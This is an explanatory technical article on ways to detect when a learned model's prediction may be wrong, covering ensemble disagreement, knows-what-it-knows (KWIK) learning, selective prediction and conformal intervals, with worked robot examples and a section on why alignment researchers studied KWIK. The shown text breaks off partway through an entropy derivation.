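# Ensemble disagreement, knows-what-it-knows learning and abstention as signals for when to distrust a model

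## What could tell an agent that one of its models is wrong?

In machine learning, a model is a rule that a computer has learned from past observations and that predicts an outcome from an input, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray. An agent (a robot, or a program that chooses actions) uses models to predict the effects of its actions. A model that predicts what will happen in the agent's surroundings is called a world-model. Learned models make mistakes, but these are hard for the agent to notice because it has to act before it gets the correct answer, if it ever gets one. It therefore needs a quantity that it can compute without the correct answer and use in place of the error as a warning that a prediction may be wrong.

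Researchers have extensively studied four signals that a model may be wrong. Ensemble disagreement measures how much a group of models for the same task differ in their predictions. A knows-what-it-knows learner must either predict accurately or return "I don't know". In selective prediction, a model abstains (declines to predict) when its confidence is low. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction, and uses past errors to determine how large the set must be.

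Suppose a robot delivers parcels between buildings. It needs a grip of at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, to drive at its normal speed. Three models predict the grip of the floor ahead from a camera image. Engineers trained all three on dry floors, with a grip of about 0.8, and on wet floors, with a grip of about 0.5. The robot then reaches a sheet of ice whose true grip is 0.1. The ice looks like a wet floor on camera, and the models predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52.

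Nothing in those three numbers looks wrong. Ordinary models return a prediction for every input, however poor that prediction is likely to be (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*). They can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image classifier mistook for a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with certainties of 83.14% and 87.63%. For settings where a single mistake can be a catastrophe, *Reliable prediction*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, asks for a predictor that is either reliable or able to indicate when it may not be.

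*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a general solution, which pairs the model m with a score g that should be high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones. If g(x) is at least a fixed threshold τ, the system outputs the model's prediction for the input x. Otherwise it abstains, often written as ⊥, and the decision depends on a fallback, a person or a new observation. Any function that separates errors from correct predictions can serve as g.

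### What a learner takes for granted

Learning starts from a hypothesis class, the set of all rules the learner can consider. The learner picks one that does well on the training data, in the hope that it will also do well on new data.

Part of that hope rests on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is in the class. If grip depends on temperature as well as shine, but every rule in the robot's class looks only at shine, the class does not contain the true rule, however much data the robot collects. The choice of class also determines how uncertain the learner appears to be. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit every observation so far. In their drawing, each hypothesis is a rectangle that classifies the points inside it as positive. When the class contains only upright rectangles, the remaining hypotheses all agree about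 two of three new points. When tilted rectangles are added, with the same data, they agree about none. Hypotheses can therefore agree because the class is narrow, just as easily as because the evidence is good.

The other common assumption is that the data are independent draws from one distribution, meaning that every example comes from the same unchanging source and no example influences another. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Covariate shift is the milder case in which the inputs differ but the rule linking input to outcome stays the same, as when a rainy month brings the robot more wet floors. The ice is a worse kind of shift because a familiar kind of image now goes with a grip that was not in the models' data.

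Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin to show how a shift undermines any estimate of uncertainty. We can compute a confidence interval for the coin's bias from a run of independent tosses. But if someone might swap the coin between tosses, the interval loses its meaning, and assessing uncertainty becomes as hard as prediction.

Watching the new inputs closely is not enough to fix this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for an observer who knows the full old distribution of inputs and answers and the full new distribution of inputs. The observer can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if an assumption about the shift determines how the new answers depend on the new inputs. The paper's example compares covariate shift with label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes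 but each outcome still produces the same kind of input. Both shifts can produce exactly the same new inputs but different error rates for the classifier, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one shift will be wrong under the other. The robot has the same problem because a month of shiny floors could mean rain or frost, and the images alone don't show which.

### Chance and ignorance

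Uncertainty about an outcome can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance and remains even when the true rule is known, or epistemic, meaning it comes from what the learner does not know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can look up only the meaning of the word. The difference matters to an agent because gathering information is worthwhile only when the uncertainty is epistemic.

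The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on the set-up, however. If wet floors and ice produce identical images, a robot with only a camera must treat the difference between them as chance. If the robot also has a thermometer, the same doubt becomes ignorance, which it can reduce with data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point about added measurements in general. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing that the two-way split is too coarse for what researchers use it to do, and that measures of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and its losses.

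A more practical difficulty is that estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave part of it out. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, list five sources: a hypothesis class that lacks the true rule, systematic bias in what the learner picks from that class, chance in which data it receives, randomness in training, and distribution shift. The usual methods capture only part of the variation among fitted models and miss systematic bias. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had argued that very flexible classes, such as those of deep neural networks, make it safe to assume that the true rule is in the class or close to it. Jiménez and colleagues accept much of this but reply that bias still arises, because finite data and the techniques used to prevent overfitting pull a network's predictions away from the truth.

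Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show where the missing part sits. They draw outcomes from each model's own predictions and score how implausible those outcomes are under the true distribution. The average score, over all the models, splits into three terms:

expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic uncertainty + aleatoric uncertainty

The bias is the distance between the models' average prediction and the truth. The epistemic term is the spread of the models around their average, and the aleatoric term is the average randomness in their predictions. Only the bias requires correct answers to compute. On the ice, the robot can compute that its models average 0.50 and lie within 0.03 of one another, but not that the average is 0.40 too high. Alamri and colleagues quote a warning by Bickford Smith and colleagues that uncertainty alone does not reliably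 show whether to trust a model, and that some grounding outside the model is crucial.

### Misses, false alarms and the price of stopping

A signal misses an error when it lets a wrong prediction through, and it raises a false alarm when it blocks a correct one. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, and a signal flags 100, 40 of them wrong. The signal has missed 10 errors and raised 60 false alarms. The acceptance rate, the share of inputs on which the model answers, is 90%. The selective risk, the error rate among those answers, has fallen from 5% to 1.1%.

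Whether the signal helps overall depends on how much worse a slip is than a stop. If a slip is as bad as 100 stops, the signal cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 5,000 stops to 1,100 (ten slips and 100 stops). If a slip is only as bad as two stops, the total rises from 100 to 120, and the robot would do better without the signal. The calculation also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of a robot that can wait in a corridor for help but not of an aircraft about to touch down.

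In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They judged each monitor by how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains, and how much it reduces availability. Changing a monitor's threshold trades these against each other. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this trade-off, which is to plot the error rate against the share of inputs the model rejects.

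Signals are harder to compare when some of them change the model they are used to check. A method that makes the model worse may create mistakes that are easy to catch, and then score well for catching them. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the error rate among accepted inputs over all thresholds, which rewards both making fewer errors and detecting them. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method ConfidNet was better at telling errors from correct predictions than a simpler baseline, which averages a network's confidence over several runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. But the baseline's classifier made fewer errors to begin with, and the baseline scored better on the combined measure.

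### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong prediction

Many proposed signals detect inputs unlike the training data, on the theory that models fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish this task from finding the inputs a given model gets wrong. A model can be right on an unfamiliar input or wrong on one that resembles its training data.

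A network that classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly still classified 80.4% correctly when the images were brightened by a factor of two, though it had not been trained on such images. A signal that rejected every brightened image would have raised a false alarm four times out of five. The network also made errors on familiar inputs, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Similarly, the robot may make a correct prediction on an unfamiliar blue carpet, but it makes a wrong one on the ice, which looks familiar.

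Even a perfect detector of foreign data can miss some of a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector, which rejected every image from outside the training distribution and accepted every image from inside it. In 18 tests where the foreign images showed kinds of object that the model had no label for, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. It did worse when the foreign images were distorted or when an attacker had altered them.

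Signals based on the model's uncertainty can also confuse unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if it shares the features that tell them apart. Conversely, photographs from the same source as the training data produce high uncertainty when they show several objects. Some work on abstention distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose outcome is unclear, from novelty rejection, for inputs from regions with little or no training data.

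An agent that must avoid acting on errors should monitor for wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) holds that a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence, but *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimized to detect unfamiliar inputs did less well at detecting failures. Dario and colleagues use both kinds of monitor and also check that the aircraft is within the operating conditions the system was designed for. Even among the training images in their runway collection, only 7,868 of 12,212 passed that check.

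### The four signals on the ice

We can compare the ice with a second floor that is half dry. Its true grip is 0.65, and the models predict 0.55, 0.64 and 0.76. The settings below are invented, but the computations are simple versions of the real ones.

Disagreement here is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. The knows-what-it-knows learner treats the three models as the hypotheses not yet ruled out. It answers only if their predictions lie within 0.05 of one another; otherwise it outputs ⊥ and then learns the true grip. For selective prediction, each model also gives the probabilities that the floor is dry and that it is wet. The larger of the two, averaged over the models, is the confidence, and the robot abstains when it is below 0.90. For the conformal interval, the engineers measured the errors of the average prediction on dry and wet floors held out of training, and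 found that a margin of 0.08 was enough for a 90% guarantee. The interval is the average prediction plus or minus that margin.

| Signal | Half-dry floor (true grip 0.65) | Ice (true grip 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Knows-what-it-knows | ⊥ | predicts 0.50 |
| Selective prediction | confidence 0.60: abstains | confidence 0.97: predicts 0.50 |
| Conformal interval | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

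## How can a learner answer only when it knows?

A learner that must answer every question will sometimes have to guess. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let the learner return ⊥ ("I don't know") instead, and worked out how often it would need to. Their framework, known as KWIK, was meant for agents that explore, and drew on exploration algorithms such as Rmax, which separate what they have measured accurately from what they have not. KWIK requires that, with high probability, the learner give no inaccurate answers in an entire run.

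### The protocol

The learner and its environment both know a hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The largest error that still counts as accurate is ε, and the largest acceptable probability of failure is δ. The environment picks a true rule h\* from H and keeps it hidden. Then these steps repeat:

1. The environment picks an input x.
2. The learner returns a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the right answer, y = h\*(x). One larger error makes the whole run a failure.
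4. After ⊥, the learner observes the answer, possibly with noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. A learner that always returned ⊥ would meet that condition, so the total number of ⊥s must also stay below a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally, B grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define the class.

The environment can choose both h\* and the inputs in whatever way is worst for the learner. KWIK assumes nothing about where inputs come from, so its guarantee holds under any covariate shift. It does assume realizability and that h\* stays the same throughout the run.

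Li and colleagues compare KWIK with two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies a batch of answered examples and must then predict accurately on new inputs from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, it must answer every input. The guarantee limits how many answers are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong or when the last mistake will come.

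| Framework | Source of the inputs | When the learner sees the right answer | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | one fixed distribution | during an initial batch | errors after the batch |
| Mistake-bound | an adversary | after a mistake | number of mistakes |
| KWIK | an adversary | after ⊥ | number of ⊥s, with no inaccurate answers |

Step 4 is essential because it gives the learner an observation each time it returns ⊥. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), by contrast, studies a setting in which a learner that abstains never finds out the right answer. One of its examples is a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question. An agent can rely on the KWIK bounds only if a measurement or a person supplies the answer each time it returns ⊥.

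### Enumeration

The simplest general KWIK algorithm keeps a list, called the version space, of every rule that fits the observations so far. If all the rules on the list predict the same outcome for a new input, the algorithm returns that outcome. Otherwise it returns ⊥ ("I don't know"), observes the right answer and deletes every rule that got it wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot must predict whether it will slip at normal speed. It can detect whether a floor is shiny and whether it is freezing, and its class contains four rules. *Shiny* predicts a slip on every shiny floor, and *Freezing* predicts one on every freezing floor. *Both* predicts a slip only on floors that are shiny and freezing, and *Never* predicts no slips. The true rule is *Both*.

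| Floor | *Shiny* | *Freezing* | *Both* | *Never* | Output | Observation | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shiny, warm | slip | safe | safe | safe | ⊥ | safe | *Freezing*, *Both*, *Never* |
| dull, freezing | deleted | slip | safe | safe | ⊥ | safe | *Both*, *Never* |
| shiny, freezing | deleted | deleted | slip | safe | ⊥ | slip | *Both* |

The robot returned ⊥ three times, one fewer than the number of rules, which is the most possible. The true rule fits every observation, so the algorithm never deletes it. When all the remaining rules agree, their answer is correct because the true rule is among them. If they disagree, the algorithm returns ⊥ and then deletes at least one wrong rule. It starts with |H| rules and always keeps the true one, so it can return ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. This proof requires a finite class of rules and observations without noise.

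The algorithm can also answer before it has found the true rule. All four rules predict that a dull, warm floor is safe, so the robot could have answered correctly on such a floor from the start.

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a small class with a bar that has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group of customers could take 2ⁿ ⊥s, or 1,024 with ten customers. But there are only n(n − 1) ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 ⊥s for the same ten customers.

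However, enumerating the remaining hypotheses is often impractical. Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that storing them all can take an exponential amount of memory. Practical algorithms therefore need a shortcut for checking whether the remaining hypotheses agree.

### Infinite classes

For linear rules, algebra provides the shortcut. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a network and wants the cheapest path. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers. The cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector with a hidden weight vector w, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The true weights are [1, 2, 0]. Each of the three possible paths includes four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], and the paths differ only in their other edges:

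- top: [0, 0, 1] twice
- middle: [1, 0, 0]
- bottom: [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0]

The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might then produce the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations perfectly. Under those weights, the two distinctive edges of the top path cost 2 in total, compared with 1 for the middle path. The agent would therefore keep taking the middle path forever and never learn that the top path's two edges actually cost 0.

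A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations already determine. The vector [0, 0, 0] has cost 0 under any weights. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path is worse than the middle one. But no combination of the observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so its cost could be anything and the learner returns ⊥. Once the agent tries the top path and observes a cost of 0, it can solve for all three weights.

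Each ⊥ adds a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and there can be only d such vectors in d dimensions. The learner therefore returns ⊥ at most d times, even though the class contains infinitely many rules. The regression's perfect fit could not show whether its prediction for [0, 0, 1] was right, because many other weights fitted just as well and gave different predictions for that edge.

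Another example shows that a learner can give exact answers before it knows the true rule. The learner must predict the distance from any point on a plane to a hidden point. Two observed distances usually narrow the hidden point down to two candidates, which are mirror images across the line through the observed locations. Every point on that line is equally far from both candidates, so the learner can already predict the distance from any point on it. One more observation, away from the line, identifies the hidden point.

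### Several kinds of model at once

An agent may not know which kind of model suits its world. The union algorithm of Li and colleagues runs a separate KWIK learner for each kind and answers only when all the remaining learners make the same prediction. Otherwise it returns ⊥ ("I don't know"), passes the right answer to the learners that also returned ⊥, and removes any learner whose prediction was wrong.

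In the paper's example, one class contains the rules f(x) = |x − c|, the distance from x to an unknown point c. The other contains the straight lines f(x) = mx + b. The first two inputs are 2 and 8. Neither learner can predict the answer for either input, so the algorithm returns ⊥ both times and observes the answers 2 and 4.

Each learner now has one rule left. The distance rule has c = 4, and the line has m = 1/3 and b = 4/3. For the next input, 1, the distance rule predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3. Either learner running alone would have answered, but because they disagree, the union algorithm returns ⊥. It then observes the answer 3, removes the line learner and makes all later predictions with c = 4.

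If the agent had considered only lines, it would have answered 5/3 and been wrong. Comparing lines with another class exposed this error, which the line learner could not have found from its own version space.

The number of ⊥s is at most the sum of the separate learners' bounds plus k − 1, where k is the number of classes, because each disagreement removes at least one learner. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − k, but its proof gives k − 1.) Here the limit is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The algorithm output only three ⊥s because both learners learned from the first two observations.

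### When outcomes involve chance

If the outcome is partly random, one observation can't show that a rule is wrong. Suppose the robot slips on wet tiles with an unknown probability p. A KWIK learner doesn't have to predict each slip, only to estimate p to within ε. It returns ⊥ for the first T crossings, records how often it slips, and then uses that frequency as its answer. The number of crossings it needs is

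T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

With ε and δ both equal to 0.05, this comes to 738 crossings. Reducing δ to 0.005 for more confidence raises the total to only 1,199, but halving ε for more precision raises it to 2,952.

This ⊥ reflects epistemic uncertainty alone. If the robot slips on half of its crossings, it will eventually always answer 0.5 for wet tiles instead of returning ⊥. The outcome of each crossing is just as uncertain as before, but the robot has nothing more to learn about p.

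Noise also increases the number of times a learner may have to abstain when learning linear rules. The bound rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. The learner makes a least-squares estimate and answers only if it has enough earlier observations that are close to the new input and suitable for estimating its outcome. Balsubramani mentions a much smaller bound, roughly d/ε², for an adversary that cannot adapt its inputs to what the learner does.

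The union algorithm needs a similar change. Its noisy version adds up the squared errors of two disagreeing learners over many inputs and uses the totals to decide which learner to trust.

### The price of never being wrong

Some rules are easy to learn with a few mistakes but extremely hard to learn with none. Suppose a door opens for just one setting of n switches. A mistake-bound learner can predict "shut" every time and will be wrong only once, when it sees the right setting. A KWIK learner cannot rule out that a setting it hasn't seen is the right one. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that it may have to return ⊥ as many as 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times with 20 switches, to avoid that one mistake.

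Conjunctions, rules that require several conditions to hold together, have the same problem. Li and colleagues report that a mistake-bound learner needs at most n + 1 mistakes to learn a conjunction of n yes-or-no variables, while a KWIK learner may need a number of ⊥s that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). This is because the variables can be grouped into n/2 pairs, and 2^(n/2) different conjunctions require one variable from each pair. An input that switches on exactly one variable in each pair satisfies only one of these conjunctions, so learning them is equivalent to the door example with n/2 switches.

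A problem's mistake bound is never larger than its KWIK bound. A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses whenever it would have returned ⊥, and each guess adds at most one mistake.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner up to k mistakes. They also change the protocol so that the learner sees the right answer after every input, whether or not it answered.

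With one mistake allowed and two possible outcomes, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules predict each outcome. If the minority contains fewer than √|H| rules, the learner returns the majority's prediction; otherwise it returns ⊥. Each ⊥ before the mistake eliminates at least √|H| rules, so there are at most √|H| of them. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than √|H| rules remain, and ordinary enumeration on those rules returns ⊥ at most √|H| more times. The total is at most 2√|H|, compared with |H| − 1 for enumeration alone.

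In general, k mistakes reduce the number of ⊥s to at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a class of one million rules, the limits are:

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum number of ⊥s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always follows the majority. Each mistake at least halves the version space, so 20 mistakes are more than enough.

If a slip is again as bad as 100 stops, the robot should accept one slip to avoid almost a million stops, and a second to avoid another 1,700. Going from two slips to five would avoid only 80 stops per slip, too few to justify the extra slips. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the algorithm cannot ensure that the mistake it is allowed is minor.

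For some classes, the learner needs far fewer mistakes and ⊥s. Suppose an alarm sounds if any switch in an unknown subset of n switches is on. If a switch already known to be in the subset is on, the alarm will sound. Otherwise, the algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues counts the undecided switches that are on. If there are two or more, it predicts that the alarm will sound. If there is exactly one, it returns ⊥, and the answer shows whether that switch belongs to the subset. Each mistake rules out at least two switches, so the learner makes at most n/2 mistakes, and its mistakes and ⊥s together never exceed n.

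Li and colleagues asked whether some measure of a class's "dimension" could give KWIK bounds directly. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) provides such a measure for problems with two outcomes and no noise. For a given limit on mistakes, it is the largest number of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on any deterministic learner. The paper also gives an algorithm that never exceeds this number.

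Their example has four rules, each answering "yes" up to a threshold of 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adversary shows the inputs 2, 3 and 4 and replies "yes" to 2 and 3, so each reply eliminates only one rule. A learner that may not make mistakes must return ⊥ on all three inputs, so no such learner can do better than enumeration on this class.

### Learning from a fixed batch

Many models learn from one set of data and then receive no more correct answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what such a model can guarantee if it must never be wrong. Like enumeration, their strategy answers where every rule in the version space agrees and abstains elsewhere. If the true rule is in the class, every answer is correct.

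If a learner answers only when all the rules that fit the data agree, no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. When two of these rules disagree, either could be true, so any answer risks being wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that this strategy differs from the usual practice of abstaining when a confidence score is below a threshold.

For a finite class, the share of inputs on which the learner abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. To see why, suppose the rules in some group, including the true one, disagree somewhere on a share t of all inputs. The whole group can survive training only if all m examples miss that region, which has a probability of at most (1 − t)ᵐ. There are at most 2^|H| groups to consider. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner abstains on no more than

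(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of its inputs. With 100 rules and δ = 0.05, that is 7.2% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 10,000.

If realizability holds, the learner makes no errors on inputs from any source. The limit on abstentions also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the training data. If they don't, the learner may abstain on all of them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no general limit on abstentions exists for infinite classes. Even with linear classifiers, which separate two groups of points with a flat boundary, some distributions force an error-free learner to abstain on everything. A limit can be guaranteed for more favorable data, such as points drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped distributions.

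The test is practical for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new point to its training data, first with one label and then with the other. If a flat boundary can still separate the data in both cases, the learner abstains. If only one label works, it returns that label.

The points where such a learner abstains are also the ones whose labels it would learn from. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) uses this connection to derive guarantees for active learning, in which the learner chooses which labels to request.

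### When the true rule is missing

These guarantees against errors all fail if the true rule is not in the class. We can see how by removing *Both* from the robot's list and repeating the run.

| Floor | *Shiny* | *Freezing* | *Never* | Output | What happens | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shiny, warm | slip | safe | safe | ⊥ | safe | *Freezing*, *Never* |
| dull, freezing | deleted | slip | safe | ⊥ | safe | *Never* |
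| shiny, freezing | deleted | deleted | safe | safe | slip | *Never* |

The algorithm correctly returned ⊥ whenever its rules disagreed and deleted only wrong rules, yet on the ice it answers "safe" with the same apparent certainty as a learner that has found the truth. Under the KWIK protocol it would keep doing so, because it receives the right answer only after returning ⊥, and with one rule left it never returns ⊥ again. A real robot might notice that no rule fits, but only after it has slipped.

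Enumeration checks whether it has deleted every rule, which would mean the true rule was not in the class. With only two possible outcomes, it can never delete every rule. It deletes rules only after a disagreement, when at least one rule predicts each outcome, so at least one rule always survives. With three or more outcomes, the check can work, but only if the right answer is one that no remaining rule predicted.

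The order of the floors also matters, because it can determine whether the same class leads to an accident or only to unnecessary caution. If the ice had come first, the robot would have returned ⊥, observed the slip and deleted *Never*. A shiny, warm floor would then have deleted *Shiny*, leaving *Freezing*. That rule is also wrong, but its errors are false alarms on dull, freezing floors.

The problem also affects learners that don't use enumeration. Li and colleagues require the bound on ⊥s to hold even when the true rule is outside the class, though in that case they don't require the answers to be accurate. A learner that meets this requirement will eventually stop returning ⊥, even in a world it cannot represent. If an agent has stopped returning ⊥, that shows only that its remaining rules agree.

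A larger class of rules is less likely to omit the true one, but it makes the learner abstain more. There are four combinations of shiny or dull and freezing or warm, and so 16 possible rules for predicting a slip from them. If these two features determine the outcome, a class with all 16 must contain the true rule. But for any combination the robot has not yet tried, half of the remaining rules predict a slip and half do not, so the learner has to abstain. The robot must then try every combination, and the learner only memorizes the results, because it can't generalize unless the class leaves some rules out.

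Li and colleagues left open the case where the class of rules the learner considers does not contain the true rule. Zhang and Chaudhuri later analyzed a mild version, in which the true rule differs from some rule in the class on at most l inputs. They proved that, for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes. Any input could be an exception, so a learner that eventually starts answering will sometimes answer on an exception.

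Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the requirement that the learner be able to represent its environment exactly. An efficient learner of this kind still leads to an efficient algorithm for an agent that learns by acting. But they also find that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even on simple problems.

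For batch learning, Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* instead aims for a learner that, wherever it answers, matches the performance of the best rule in the class. This guarantee is weaker than being right, because if *Never* is the best rule available, a learner that matches it will still drive onto the ice at full speed.

### Why alignment researchers took up KWIK

AI alignment researchers, who try to build AI systems that act as people intend, became interested in KWIK because it allows arbitrary inputs but forbids errors. Arbital describes a powerful but unreliable system that predicts how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. The system's users want to rely on its prediction when it is trustworthy and otherwise ask the person, whose answer then becomes training data.

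This is the KWIK protocol with a human providing the observations. Arbital's example has 100 experts, at least one of which gives good predictions. If all the experts with a good record so far agree to within ε, the system returns one of their predictions. Otherwise, it returns ⊥, asks the person and adjusts each expert's standing.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call the underlying problem inductive ambiguity identification. They want a system to detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and to consult a person only then. They seek guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and cite KWIK as a precedent.

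Their main illustration is an old parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy day, so the network learned to measure brightness. They add a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory made microscope slides of different kinds of insects on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the insects apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

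A KWIK learner could avoid the tank error if its class included both a rule about brightness and a rule about the shape of the tank. The rules would agree on every training photograph but disagree about a Soviet tank under clouds, so the learner would return ⊥. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* notes that a person in this position might ask which category was meant, and describe the difference in words or make new pictures that distinguish the candidates. But if the rules could use only brightness, they would not disagree. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that track their uncertainty over many possible rules. These classifiers work if they have the right variables, but it is difficult in practice to ensure that they do.

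Arbital notes that KWIK-learnability is hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small, finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) repeats this and adds realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct, as a main problem. An agent's hypotheses have to fit inside the agent, so none of them is likely to describe the whole world correctly.

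The same talk describes an attempt to weaken the assumption. The system starts with a distribution Q over possible rules, which may be wrong, while the true rule comes from an unknown distribution P. A "grain of truth" condition requires that, for every rule f and some fixed number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

If k is 10, for example, a rule with a 50% chance of being true must start with a probability of at least 5%. Early results from unfinished work suggested that a system meeting this condition could do well and avoid catastrophic behavior in at least some cases. The system can meet the condition even if it badly misjudges a rule's probability, but not if it leaves out a rule that might be true. If *Both* has any chance of being true, the robot must give it some probability from the start.

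## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure?

A knows-what-it-knows learner returns ⊥ ("I don't know") when the rules that fit its observations disagree. Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large data set, so engineers usually train a few networks as an ensemble and compare their predictions. This comparison resembles the learner's test but lacks its guarantee.

### Building a deep ensemble

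A deep ensemble consists of neural networks that differ only in the random choices of their training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of one value for each. The main steps are:

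1. Give each of M networks different random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole data set, in a different random order.
3. Use a loss that is lowest, on average, when the network predicts the true probabilities.
4. Average the networks' predictions.

Older ensemble methods often vary the data too. Each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this sampling made their ensembles worse, so they trained every member on the same data.

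When the outcome is a number, each network predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. Suppose each of the delivery robot's three models predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. The models predict a grip of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.76 on the half-dry floor, and this disagreement raises the ensemble's standard deviation to 0.10. They predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 on the ice, which raises it only to 0.052.

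Agreement within an ensemble proves less than agreement within a version space. Five networks are only five samples from one training procedure, which favors some of the rules that fit the data over others. The ensemble may therefore leave out a rule that fits just as well but predicts something else.

Ensembles do have one advantage when the class lacks the true rule. They combine their members, and the combination can predict better than any single rule in the class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes the true rule is in the class and gradually selects the best one.

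### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The usual way to measure disagreement about probabilities starts from entropy, which is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of a prediction p, in nats, is H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. A prediction that gives one outcome a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0, and a prediction that gives two outcomes even odds has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

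Let p₁ to p_M be the members' predictions and p̄ their average. Since p̄ is an average, we can write its entropy as an average over the members:

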